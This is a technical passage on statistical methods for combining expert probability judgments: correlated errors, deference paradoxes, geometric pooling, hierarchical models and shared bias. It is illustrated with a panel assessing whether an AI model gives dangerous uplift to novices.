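If r is 0.5 and the average report stays the same, the decision maker moves to 36% after hearing the invented panel. A panel of unlimited size would move her only to 45%, so she could never reach 86%. The four experts are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Adding a fifth who overlaps with them as much as they overlap with each other would raise that number to 1.67, while adding one whose evidence was completely separate would raise it to 2.6.

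Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for estimates of a quantity. They found that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and derived bounds on how precise the combined information can be. When sources are dependent, the value of an additional one can fall very rapidly. For example, if each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the correlation r between any two experts' errors is 0.5, averaging any number of experts leaves a standard deviation of at least 7. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, concludes that it is worth either training experts to form relatively independent opinions or modelling the dependence. Organisers of a panel on AI danger could give some members different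 tests to run, or have them answer before reading the developer's own assessment.

Even a panel with r = 0 can mislead if all its members are biased in the same direction. If the decision maker believed that every expert on the invented panel reported one log-odds unit too high, the neutral average would be −1.20. The actual average is −1.19, so her probability would stay at 10% whatever the correlation.

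### When an expert gets a negative weight

For quantities, the standard model comes from Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. It extends the single-expert model by giving the experts' errors a joint normal distribution. The decision maker puts their variances and covariances in a matrix and inverts it. Each expert's weight is the sum of his row in the inverse, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. For two unbiased experts with standard deviations s1 and s2, and a decision maker whose own prior is flat, this comes to

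weight of expert 1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

and expert 2 gets the remainder.

Suppose the decision maker is again estimating how many percentage points an AI model adds to novices' success rate. A careful expert, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, says 10. An erratic expert, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, says 13. If their errors are independent, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 10.6. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weights are (4 − 1.6)/1.8 = 1.33 and −0.33, and the combined estimate is 9, which is lower than either expert's.

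This surprising result follows from the assumptions. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice the spread, the erratic expert tends to make the same errors as the careful one, but 1.6 times as large. When his estimate is higher than hers, the likely reason is that something has pushed both estimates up, his more than hers. The decision maker can therefore use the 3-point gap to estimate the careful expert's error. Under these assumptions, the best estimate is a third of the gap, or 1 point, and subtracting it from 10 gives 9.

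The erratic expert's weight turns negative when r exceeds s1/s2, which is 0.5 here. At exactly 0.5, his opinion adds nothing. At 0.8 it is as useful as at 0, since the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89 in both cases, compared with 1 for the careful expert alone. A high correlation between two unequal experts can therefore help the decision maker, because she can infer part of their shared error from the difference between their answers.

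This can be sensible if she knows why the errors are correlated. Perhaps both experts extrapolate from the same early trial, and the erratic one relies on it more. A record of past estimates could also show that when he estimated higher than his colleague, the truth tended to be lower than both estimates.

Without such a reason or record, a negative weight more likely means that she has guessed the correlation badly. The combined estimate is 10.2 at a correlation of 0.4, 9 at 0.8, and 7.75 at 0.95. Raising her guess from 0.4 to 0.8 is therefore enough to make the report of 13 pull her estimate down instead of up. At a correlation of 1, the model would make her certain that the answer is 7 and that both experts are several points too high.

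The gap between the two estimates offers a rough check on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.8, the gap would have a standard deviation of only 1.3, so a gap of 3 would be rather surprising. It would be much less surprising with independent errors, where the standard deviation is 2.2. A decision maker who is unsure could ignore the erratic expert and use the estimate of 10. If her assumptions were right after all, this would raise her standard deviation only from 0.89 to 1.

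### Measuring and modelling the dependence

According to Koliander and colleagues, most early supra-Bayesian models treated the covariances between experts' errors as known. In other fields, calibration questions provide some evidence about these covariances. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) examined 28 panels from TU Delft studies and recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.55 in a nuclear-safety panel of eight experts and 0.32 in a panel of five investment managers.

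The nuclear panel's errors were correlated in this way. All eight experts were too low on 8 of the 23 calibration questions, and all eight were too high on another 2. If they had erred independently, each with his own tendency to guess low, we would expect all eight to be too low on fewer than one question. Correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. The decision maker cannot use these figures directly as r in the formula, because they count only the direction of each error. If the errors were normal and centred on the truth, an average of 0.55 for direction would correspond to an r of about 0.76.

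Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels, which they thought might be weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected. But the panels where they could reject it tended to have the most calibration questions, so the test may have been unable to detect dependence in panels with few questions.

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. It lets the decision maker model dependence between experts without assuming that their errors are normal. In *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions*, Jouini and Clemen (1996) describe each expert's bias and precision in his own distribution and the dependence between experts in the copula. If the decision maker has a flat prior, her posterior density is then the product of the experts' densities and a copula factor that equals 1 everywhere if the experts are independent.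 They recommend Frank's copula, a family with a single dependence value for the whole panel. To set this value, someone who knows the experts could, for example, consider two of them each estimating two quantities, and judge the probability that both experts' errors are larger on the second quantity or both are smaller. With normal errors, a probability of two in three would mean an r of 0.5. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, instead use pairwise correlations, which could represent a panel where only some members are colleagues.

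These models have performed disappointingly in tests. For the nuclear panel, Kallen and Cooke set the correlation in Frank's copula to the measured average. The combined distribution got a calibration score of 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights. (The score is roughly the probability of a mismatch this large between forecasts and outcomes if the forecasts were accurate.) For the investment managers, the scores were 0.02 and 0.12.

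Save (2025), in *Decoupled Copula Models*, tested several copulas on 47 expert studies with 548 calibration questions. He left out one question at a time, estimated the experts' biases and dependence from the rest, and checked how well the result fitted the omitted answer. Frank's copula did better than assuming independence 44% of the time and worse the rest of the time, and none of the copulas had a clear advantage. Correcting the experts' biases helped more than modelling their dependence.

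This does not make it safe to put r = 0 into the log-odds formula. Save interprets the poor fit of the more flexible copulas as a sign of overfitting. Studies of this kind often have fewer than 15 calibration questions, which is very little data for estimating how the experts' errors are correlated, so a model that ignores dependence can do better than one that estimates it badly. A panel on AI danger would usually have even less data, and the decision maker would have to rely on judgment. In the experiments in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), training and experience with the variables both somewhat improved people's judgments of correlation, and averaging one person's answers from several assessment methods could also help.

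## The argument for conditioning instead of averaging

The argument for conditioning instead of averaging applies even to a decision maker who can hardly estimate how her experts' errors are related, and who may therefore think averaging is safer. It has three premises. First, an expert's report is a fact about the world, so D's writing down 60% is an event like any other. Second, before she reads the report, the decision maker has probabilities for what it might be, both if the model is dangerous and if it is not. Third, when she learns a fact, her new probability of danger should be the one she had already assigned to danger supposing that fact were true. Statisticians call this last step conditioning and calculate it with Bayes' rule.

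Together the premises imply that her posterior should be P(dangerous | the reports she heard), so an average of the reports is acceptable only if it equals that number. The premise about conditioning has a simple defence. Suppose she thinks that half of the cases in which D reports 60% involve a dangerous model. If she plans to move to 40% when he reports 60%, she plans to hold a probability that she already considers wrong for those cases. Most objections concern the other premise, that she has probabilities for the reports before she hears them.

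### Why averaging clashes with deference

It seems reasonable to adopt an expert's probability when you hear only that expert, and to average the experts' probabilities when you hear two. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that no coherent decision maker can plan to do both unless she is certain that the experts will agree.

Let Y and Z be the two reports, which she has not yet heard, and suppose she will give them fixed positive weights a and 1 − a. If she hears Y alone, she adopts it. But her probability at that point must also equal the average of the posteriors she might reach after hearing Z as well. Writing E[Z | Y] for the value of Z she expects once she knows Y,

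Y = aY + (1 − a)E[Z | Y], and therefore E[Z | Y] = Y.

By the same reasoning, E[Y | Z] = Z. The first of these results gives E[YZ] = E[Y²], and the second gives E[YZ] = E[Z²], so

E[(Y − Z)²] = E[Y²] − 2E[YZ] + E[Z²] = 0.

A square is never negative, so if its average is zero, Y and Z are equal with probability 1.

Suppose the decision maker starts at 10%, hears D say 60%, and adopts that figure. B has partly different evidence, so she expects his report to be closer to where she started, perhaps around 35%. If she plans to average the two reports equally, she expects to end at about 48%. But if she expects further evidence to bring her down to 48%, she should not be at 60% now. The plan works only if she expects B to say 60% whenever D does, and likewise expects D to match B.

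Weatherson credits Gallow and Richard Bradley with independent proofs of this result, but Dawid and colleagues had already derived it in 1995, in a short passage on averages that give no weight to the decision maker's prior. *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools* (Dawid and Mortera, 2020) reports a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result. The proof above does not depend on Bradley's.

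Giving some weight to the prior does not help. Let the weights be a and b for the experts and c for her prior p, all positive and adding up to 1. Deference to the first expert then requires

E[Z | Y] − p = ((1 − a)/b) × (Y − p).

Since 1 − a equals b + c, the fraction is greater than 1. An expert who has moved 10 points from the prior must therefore expect the other to have moved further, and vice versa. But the product of the two fractions is a squared correlation, which can't exceed 1.

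A negative weight on the prior, however, can be coherent. Suppose two experts and a decision maker want to predict whether the next novice will complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and all three start with a prior equivalent to having seen one success in ten attempts. Each expert then watches a separate group of ten novices, sees three succeed, and reports (1 + 3)/20, or 20%. Someone with the same prior who had watched all twenty novices would report 7/30, or about 23%. The decision maker gets the same answer by giving each report a weight of 2/3 and her prior a weight of −1/3. Her prior's weight is negative because both reports already include the prior.

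All of this applies only to someone who would defer to each expert alone. In the discussion printed with the 1995 paper, Roger Cooke wrote that he couldn't recall a real situation in which everyone had the same prior, and French complained that the assumption made the decision maker and the expert clones of each other. Christian Genest and Mark Schervish pointed out that under their own, looser definition of an expert, all the weights may be positive. Suppose the decision maker's prior is 10% and she expects an alarmist to report 30% on average. She might move her probability 0.3 points for every point his report is above or below 30%, so that a report of 60% takes her to 19%. This rule is coherent and gives the expert a positive weight, but to choose it she needs beliefs about what he tends to report, which averaging was supposed to make unnecessary.

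### Three ways out

Gallow's example shows that unequal weights don't solve the problem. A friend tells a listener that two weathermen, Al and Bert, both gave a figure of 1/3 in their forecasts, but can't remember whether each figure was for rain or for no rain. So each man's probability of rain is either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose the listener would defer to either man alone and would adopt any number they agreed on.

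Because she defers to Al, the chance of rain must be 1/3 over all the cases in which he says 1/3. It is 1/3 when Bert agrees, so it must also be 1/3 when Bert says 2/3. But she also defers to Bert, so by the same reasoning the chance in those cases must be 2/3. It can't be both, so the cases in which Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3 must have probability zero.

The argument uses only deference and the unanimity principle, not what she does when the forecasts differ. It therefore counts equally against geometric pooling, which also returns any number the experts agree on. She has to give something up, and the table shows three coherent possibilities. Gallow gives the first two. The third follows if she starts at 50% and the men have independent evidence.

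| What she hears | Defers to neither alone | Ranks Al above Bert | Gives up unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1/3 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Al says 1/3, Bert 2/3 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Both say 2/3 | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Al alone says 1/3 | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| Bert alone says 1/3 | 42% | 50% | 33% |

Gallow finds it implausible to reject a number both men agree on, and would rather give up deferring to each of them. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend his result to a larger class of pooling methods, but find it odd that, under his conditions, whether the listener can trust one expert depends on the features of the other. They examine several ways to avoid the result, including trusting the experts imperfectly and using formulas whose output can lie outside the range of the reports. The last column of the table uses such a formula, which Weatherson defends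 for experts with independent evidence.

### When everyone says 70%

Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, argues that when every member of a group puts a hypothesis at 70%, what the group should conclude depends on what the members know in common. In his example, two people start with the same probability, receive independent private evidence, and both end up at 75%. If they started at 50%, the group should be at 90%. If they started at 10%, it should be at nearly 99%. If they started at 90%, each person's evidence has made them less confident, and the group should be at 50%.

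Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call it "synergy" when opinions support each other in this way. They object that linear averaging rules synergy out, because an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it. The simplest form of their own rule multiplies the odds, so opinions of 60% and 70% combine to 78%. That form suits a question on which everyone starts at 50%. If the prior is 10% and two independent reports each give 20%, the decision maker also has to divide by the prior odds, which takes her to 36%.

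A listener can reasonably be more worried than either expert she consulted, because she has heard both reports and each expert knows only their own. If the experts accept the same assumptions about their evidence, each would also move to 36% on hearing the other's report.

The unanimity principle gives the right answer when the experts have identical information, or when one of them knows everything relevant that the other knows. It is also right if they have heard each other's probabilities and fully taken them into account, because the number they agree on then reflects what each has learned from the other. So a panel whose members all write down 70% before they meet should usually shift the decision maker's probability further than one whose members settle on 70% after a thorough discussion. Agreement reached only out of politeness is weaker evidence.

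### The best case for geometric pooling

With arithmetic averaging, the result also depends on the order of averaging and updating. If the decision maker averages the invented panel's reports and then updates on a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4, she gets 62%, as before. If the experts update first and she averages their new probabilities, she gets 54%. With a threshold of 60%, her decision would depend on whether the experts reported before or after the test, although the evidence is the same. Geometric pooling gives 55% in either order.

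Dietrich takes the name for this property, external Bayesianity, from a 1964 paper by Albert Madansky. Weatherson reports that Jeffrey Sanford Russell, John Hawthorne and Lara Buchak showed in 2015 that someone who defers to two experts over a range of questions can't average their probabilities arithmetically if that person and both experts update on outside evidence by conditioning. They suggest some form of geometric pooling instead, as do Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart. Geometric pooling is easy to calculate, respects unanimity, and gives the same result regardless of when the evidence arrives.

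It does depend on how the organisers divide up the question. Suppose two experts consider whether a model's worst hazard is chemical, biological, or below the danger threshold. One gives these outcomes 40%, 10% and 50%, and the other gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Both think it 50% likely that the model is above the threshold. But the geometric pool of the three outcomes is 22%, 22% and 56%, which puts the chance of being above the threshold at only 44%. Had the organisers asked only whether the model was above or below, the pool would have been 50%. Arithmetic averaging gives 50% both times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites O'Hagan and colleagues for the result that no formula can have both properties. (A rule that simply copies one expert is a trivial exception.)

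Lindley, and later Genest and James Zidek, answered that such tests are misplaced, because a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. This is a fair defence of an average as a summary, but it doesn't help a decision maker who intends to adopt the average as her own probability.

External Bayesianity is also a weaker argument for geometric pooling than it looks. For experts to whom she would defer individually, the correlation formula can be written as

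posterior log-odds = L0 + k(ȳ − L0),

where L0 and ȳ are again her prior log-odds and the average reported log-odds, and k is the equivalent number of independent experts. The geometric pool is the case k = 1, in which L0 cancels out. A test result that everyone sees adds the same amount to L0 and to every report, so it adds that amount to the posterior too, whatever k is. Every rule in this family therefore passes the test of order. Only the unanimity principle requires k to be 1.

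### Objections to conditioning

Nobody has all the probabilities that the argument assumes. If four experts each choose one of the eleven round numbers from 0% to 100%, they can give 14,641 different sets of answers, and no decision maker has thought about each one. In practice she might choose her likelihoods only after reading the answers, and then she could justify any posterior she likes.

A decision maker can be coherent and still hold bizarre beliefs. Dawid and colleagues describe one who considers every report between 0 and 1 equally likely from each of two experts, and who thinks that one report tells her nothing about the other. If she would adopt either expert's probability after hearing from that expert alone, she can combine the two reports in only one way. She must be certain that the event will occur if the reports add up to more than 1, and certain that it will not if they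 add up to less. Reports of 50% and 55% would make her certain that the event will occur.

She can at least write down her likelihoods before she opens the reports. She doesn't need to make 14,641 separate judgments, because the normal model derives all the likelihoods from a typical report under each hypothesis, a spread and a correlation. Averaging has the same difficulty, since moving to the panel's average amounts to assuming a particular likelihood ratio, whether or not she considered it. But that gives her no reason to trust the likelihoods she writes down.

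The person making the corrections usually knows less about the subject than the experts do, but conditioning does not require her to adjust their probabilities. If a regulator with no training in chemistry thinks a chemist knows everything she knows and reasons as she would, conditioning means deferring to him. She may also know things that he doesn't, such as what the other experts said. Genest and Schervish make a similar point about medicine, where a patient knows facts about herself that a specialist does not know or would weigh differently. The regulator's lack of expertise is a stronger objection when her correction depends on technical matters, such as how much two chemists' training overlaps.

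Elections and committees often have no single decision maker whose prior and likelihoods could enter the formula, and an institution would first have to settle whose to use. Dietrich treats the group as a virtual agent with beliefs of its own, and proposes a procedure in which nobody has to state a likelihood. Each member gives two probabilities, one based only on what everyone in the group knows and one based on everything he knows himself. Dividing the odds of the second by the odds of the first measures the strength of his private evidence. The group multiplies these ratios and applies the product to a common starting probability. If the members disagree about the shared evidence, they can pool their first answers to get that starting point. Equal weights are easier to justify in this pooling because everyone is interpreting the same information.

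Suppose the shared evidence alone would have put A at 5%, B at 10%, C at 30% and D at 40%. Their final reports are still 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%, so A and C learned nothing from their private evidence, while B and D each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The geometric pool of the probabilities based on shared evidence is 17%, and multiplying its odds by both ratios raises it to 51%. This assumes that B's and D's private evidence is independent, and that the group accepts each member's reading of their own evidence.

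A group can also discuss its members' opinions. In *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, Bradley (2007) models deliberation as Bayesian learning from others and argues that an aggregation method should be judged partly by its effects on public deliberation. In such a model, every member is a decision maker who treats the others' opinions as data, but the members are not guaranteed to reach the same probability before they have to act.

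The last common objection, that the calculation is too heavy, is true of a general model but not of the formula with k, which needs only one more subtraction and one more multiplication than a geometric average. The hard part is choosing k, which more computing power would not make easier.

### What remains for pooling

Weatherson rejects pooling as a rival to conditioning, as a constraint on reasonable priors, and as an easy approximation.

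If pooling is a rival to conditioning, it can conflict with the ordinary rules of evidence. Sometimes a report reveals exactly what the expert saw, as in Weatherson's marble examples. Those rules then determine what the listener should conclude, and a pooling formula can give a different answer. To follow the formula, she would have to give up conditioning on facts about marbles as well as on opinions. This is a strong argument against pooling as a theory of how one person should learn, but people also pool for other reasons. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew mention summarising a panel for a policymaker, tracking a group's accuracy over time, and acting on a group's behalf, and they conclude that no single strategy works for every occasion.

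A reasonable prior can lead to a posterior far from any average of the experts' reports. Suppose a decision maker hears 5%, 20%, 30% and 60% and ends at 86%. Someone who accepts conditioning might still object that she must have started with unreasonable beliefs. But 86% is correct if the four experts share nothing beyond the prior and she would have deferred to each of them. Still, a posterior so far outside the range of the reports is a good reason to ask whether she really believes that they share so little.

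Weatherson's case against pooling as an approximation is less conclusive. His shortcuts use the geometric average, and he tested them only on pairs of experts. For a larger panel whose members have a lot in common, the geometric pool may be good enough. For the invented panel, the pool is within four points of the correlation formula's answer at a correlation of 0.8, but about 35 points too low at 0.2.

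When the decision maker would defer to each expert and the experts' errors are positively correlated, the equivalent number of independent experts is at least 1, so the geometric pool leaves her too close to her prior. The pool understates the danger if the panel is on average more worried than she was, and overstates it if the panel is less worried.

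## What a panel's answers alone can and cannot show

To find the equivalent number of independent experts, the decision maker has to know how much her panelists have in common, but she rarely has a record from which to measure it. A hierarchical model lets her estimate some of this from the panel's answers. It treats the experts as draws from groups, and the groups as draws from a wider population of experts. If colleagues give nearly the same answer while different institutes disagree, she can see that a second expert from the same institute adds little. The model works well for learning how expert opinion is distributed, but inferring the truth from that distribution requires a further assumption, which she can't check against the same answers.

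### Experts, groups and a wider population

The version that later authors build on comes from Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*. They applied it to two problems: how mice respond to different doses of the bacterium *Listeria*, and how long PhD students at one school take to submit their theses. The first involved variation within and between experts, and the second added a third level. Following their advice, the decision maker puts experts with similar backgrounds or schools of thought in the same group. For a single quantity, the simplest form of the model is

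expert's estimate = centre of the expert's group + individual deviation

centre of the group = centre of all expert opinion + group deviation.

The deviations are normal with mean zero. W is the variance of the individual deviations within groups, and B is the variance of the group deviations. The decision maker has a prior for the overall centre, W and B, and updates all three on the reports. She learns about W from the scatter within each group and about B from the gaps between group averages.

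The average of a group with n members then has variance B + W/n around the overall centre, and each group's weight is inversely proportional to this variance. When B is tiny compared with W, every expert counts about the same. As B grows relative to W, group size matters less, until a group of two counts about as much as a group of twenty. Hartley and French describe this as adjusting for dependence through the weights, so the decision maker doesn't have to state a correlation for every pair of experts.

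She still has to decide which experts to group together. Hartley and French group them by clusters in their answers to calibration questions, which a panel on catastrophic AI hazards doesn't have. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, instead group experts who reasoned alike, after the last round of a Delphi exercise. In this exercise, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

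When the question is about a quantity, each expert gives a median, a lower value and an upper value. Wilson and colleagues apply the levels described above to the medians, and again to the logarithms of the gaps on either side of the median. Using logarithms guarantees that the combined median lies between the combined lower and upper values. Keeping the two gaps separate lets the combined distribution have a longer tail on one side, as many experts' distributions do.

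### The model for a one-off event

For a yes-or-no event, each expert gives one probability, so Wilson and colleagues replace the normal distribution with the beta distribution, which covers only numbers between 0 and 1. They write it as Beta(np, n(1 − p)), which has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/(n + 1), so a larger n means less scatter. They call n a prior sample size because np and n(1 − p) act like imaginary counts of cases in which the event did and did not happen.

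The model has four parts:

- Each expert's probability comes from a beta distribution around the centre of the expert's group, with sample size nW.
- Each group's centre comes from a beta distribution around an overall probability p, with sample size nB.
- The two sample sizes have gamma distributions, which cover positive numbers, so that the decision maker can revise them after seeing the reports.
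- The overall probability p has the decision maker's own prior, which might be flat between 0 and 1 if she knows nothing.

A computer then draws many values of p from the posterior distribution, and their average is the combined probability.

Suppose the sample sizes nW and nB are both 10. In a group centred on 40%, individual answers would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. For a given p, the answers of two experts in the same group would have a correlation of 0.52, and those of two experts in different groups would be uncorrelated. Raising nW makes answers within a group more alike, and raising nB brings the groups closer together.

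### Ten opinions about a pump

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the model with ten synthetic probabilities that a pump in a water pumping station will fail during a flash flood. They based the probabilities on a real workshop about flooding and infrastructure in the UK, and divided the experts into two groups according to their reasons.

| | Probabilities of pump failure | Average |
|---|---|---|
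| Group 1 (eight experts) | 0.33, 0.35, 0.39, 0.41, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Group 2 (two experts) | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | | 0.35 |
| Hierarchical model | | 0.30 |

With equal weights, group 1 has 80% of the influence because it has 80% of the people. The hierarchical model treats the answers of group 1's eight members as partly redundant. In the normal version, if W and B are equal, the variances of the two group averages are in the ratio 1.125 to 1.5, so group 1 gets 57% of the weight and group 2 gets 43%. The combined answer would then be 0.28, before accounting for the decision maker's prior.

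We can check the beta model in a similar way. With both sample sizes fixed at 10 and a flat prior, it gives about 0.34 if all ten experts are in one group, and just over 0.30 if they are split into the two groups. So most of the move away from 0.35 comes from the grouping. The result stays above 0.26, the midpoint between the two group averages, partly because two people are too few to locate the centre of group 2 precisely.

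This gives whoever forms the groups some power over the result. If the organisers found a reason to split group 1 into two groups of four, the weight of the two dissenters in the normal version would fall from 43% to 29%, and the answer would rise from 0.28 to 0.32, although nobody had changed their mind. Organisers should therefore settle the grouping from the written reasons, preferably before they see the numbers.

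The priors on the sample sizes also affect the combined probability. Wilson and colleagues gave both sample sizes gamma priors with a mean of 10, then varied that mean from 1 to 100. With a mean near 1, the combined probability stayed close to the decision maker's prior. With a mean near 100, it was nearly the same whichever prior the decision maker started with, across prior means from 0.05 to 0.5, because a decision maker who expects a large sample size believes that experts stay close to p and so treats their reports as strong evidence about it.

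The panel's answers do little to correct these settings. The eight answers in group 1 have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which would suggest an nW of around 75. But the gamma prior has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a value near 75 is almost impossible under it. With a flat prior and nB fixed at 10, the result would fall from just over 0.30 towards 0.26 as nW grew. The panel provides even less information about nB, because there is only one gap between two groups.

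### What the 0.30 is a probability of

For events, Wilson and colleagues assume that the experts' answers are centred on "the true probability". A pump could have a true probability of failure, which would be the proportion of similar floods in which similar pumps fail. But they also point out that a one-off event often has no sensible population of similar cases, even as a thought experiment. An AI model either gives serious uplift, under a definition fixed in advance, or it doesn't, so the experts' answers can't be scattered around a true probability of 30%. They can still be scattered around the centre of expert opinion.

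The developers of these models mostly acknowledge this. According to Wilson and colleagues, Albert and colleagues described the result as the true parameter or, more realistically, as a parameter representing the experts' agreement. Hartley and French call theirs "the agreement of the experts given the decision maker's prior". Wilson and colleagues write that the interpretation "needs some care", and conclude that the decision maker is learning about a distribution that "represents the population of experts". They add that this reading holds for a large panel, but that the decision maker's prior has more influence in a small one.

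The distinction affects the arithmetic as well as the wording. Suppose a decision maker's prior log-odds is L0, and she thinks of n reports with average log-odds ȳ as noisy readings of a "true" log-odds. If her prior for the true value has variance t² and each reading has error variance s², the normal formula for estimating a quantity gives

posterior mean = L0 + w(ȳ − L0), where w = nt² / (nt² + s²).

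Since w is always between 0 and 1, the answer lies between her prior and the panel's average. With more experts, w approaches 1 and the answer approaches the average. The correlation formula replaces w with k, the equivalent number of independent experts, which is at least 1 when errors are positively correlated. *Tell Me Why* (2025), which studies forecasters who see each other's probabilities but not the reasons for them, derives the same formula, including the discount for correlation. A model centred on the true probability can never have a k above 1, whatever variances its user sets, so it can't add up independent evidence.

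Suppose her prior is 10% and ten experts all report 20%. She should end at 99.7% if they all started from her prior and found separate evidence, but at 20% if they all read the same document and nothing else. The formula with w gives a little under 20% in both cases, because it doesn't account for whether the experts' evidence was separate or shared. The beta model is a more complicated kind of average, and it too would settle near 20% as more experts gave that answer.

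Sometimes the decision maker wants this kind of averaging. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses almost exactly the formula with w to combine repeated trial forecasts of one question, pulling them towards a crowd estimate or a base rate. If the trials draw on the same information and differ mainly by chance, the combined forecast from a hundred of them should be no more extreme than their average. A Delphi panel can come close to this if its members fully absorbed each other's reasons before revising their answers, but we can't tell from the final numbers whether they did.

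The decision maker can also use a hierarchical model as a first step, to estimate the centre of expert opinion. She can then treat that centre as a single report and consider what she would have expected it to be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. Suppose her own prior probability that the pump will fail is 10%. She would expect opinion to centre on about 40% if the pump is going to fail and 10% if it isn't, with a variance of 1 in log-odds. A centre of 30% then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which raises her probability to 20%. She should use a flat prior in the first step so that her own opinion isn't counted twice.

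### Why the reports cannot reveal a shared bias

Quantities don't have the problem of the missing true probability, because there usually is a true value for the experts to be right or wrong about. But they may all be wrong in the same direction. Hartley and French mention common experience and identical reading as sources of bias that several experts can share. Let θ be the truth and β the bias that everyone on the panel shares, so that

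report = θ + β + the expert's own error.

If the truth is 1 and the shared bias is 0, the reports will scatter around 1. If the truth is 0.5 and the shared bias is 0.5, they will scatter around 1 in exactly the same way. In general, adding any amount to θ and taking the same amount from β leaves every report as probable as before. The likelihood therefore depends only on the sum, which we can call S:

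P(reports | θ, β) = P(reports | S), where S = θ + β.

By Bayes' rule, it follows that

P(θ | S, reports) = P(θ | S).

Once the decision maker knows S, the reports give her no further information about the truth. With an unlimited panel, the experts' own errors average out and she learns S exactly, but how she divides S between truth and bias depends entirely on her prior beliefs about them. A hierarchical model has the same limitation, because its overall centre is S. A user who treats that centre as the truth is assuming that β is zero.

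For example, suppose the decision maker wants to know by what factor an AI model multiplies a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. She works with the base-10 logarithm of this uplift factor, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a tenfold increase. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She thinks the shared bias is as likely to be upwards as downwards, with a standard deviation of 0.5, or roughly a factor of three. Each expert's own error also has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the reports average 1.0, the noise in that average has variance 0.25 + 0.25/n, and

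posterior mean = 1.0 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25/n)

posterior variance = (0.25 + 0.25/n) / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25/n).

The table compares her results with those of someone who assumes that there is no shared bias.

| Number of experts | Posterior mean (with possible shared bias) | Standard deviation | Posterior mean (assuming none) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
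| 10 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 |

After ten experts, her standard deviation is 0.46, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.45. With these numbers, an unlimited panel that may share a bias reduces her uncertainty exactly as much as one expert who certainly has none.

If all ten experts relied on an early trial that she thinks exaggerated the effect, she might expect a shared bias of +0.5, still with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her posterior mean would then be 0.39 instead of 0.78. Suppose she would restrict the model if it multiplied a novice's chances by five or more. She would put the probability of this at 96% if she assumed no shared bias, 57% if she allowed for a bias in either direction, and 25% if she expected an upward bias. The ten reports favour one of these answers over another only to the extent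 that an average of 1.0 is slightly more probable under some of these assumptions than others. She can learn about the sum S from that average, but not how much of S is the effect and how much is shared bias.

In Wilson and colleagues' model for quantities, the decision maker's uncertainty doesn't shrink to zero as the panel grows, which they count as an advantage. This is better than the result in the last row of the table, but the remaining uncertainty comes from the ranges the experts state. If a typical expert gives a range too narrow to cover an error that all the experts share, a very large panel will end up with roughly the same narrow range. The model usually outscored equal weights on past studies, but a method can do that without detecting errors common to the whole panel.

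Gelman (2005) writes in *A Bayesian wants everybody else to be non-Bayesian* that when we combine subjective estimates, "there are no pure, unbiased data points". Even one such point would help a lot here. If the decision maker knew the true answer to a similar question on which the panel had the same bias, she could see how far the panel's average was off and correct its average on the current question by the same amount.

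### What groups and extra questions can add

Recruiting experts from different schools of thought helps if the schools' biases are independent. Suppose they are, and that the bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 is shared only within each school, not across the whole panel. Ten experts from one school leave the decision maker with a standard deviation of 0.46, as before. Five experts from each of two schools would leave 0.36, and two from each of five schools would leave 0.26. She therefore gains far more by spreading ten experts over five schools than by adding ninety more from the same school.

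She can also estimate how much the groups' biases differ from the gaps between their averages. If one group averages 0.6 and another 1.4, their biases must differ by about 0.8, apart from the experts' individual errors. But the gap would be the same if both groups were one unit too high. When she treats the groups' biases as independent with mean zero, she assumes that they tend to cancel out, as she did for individual experts before she introduced groups.

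She can learn more about the experts' biases by asking more questions. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) groups forecasters by features such as self-reported expertise, and gives each group a bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence that is the same for every question. Patterns across many questions can then help estimate that bias. A panel that judges one AI model against one threshold answers only one question, so it provides no such patterns.

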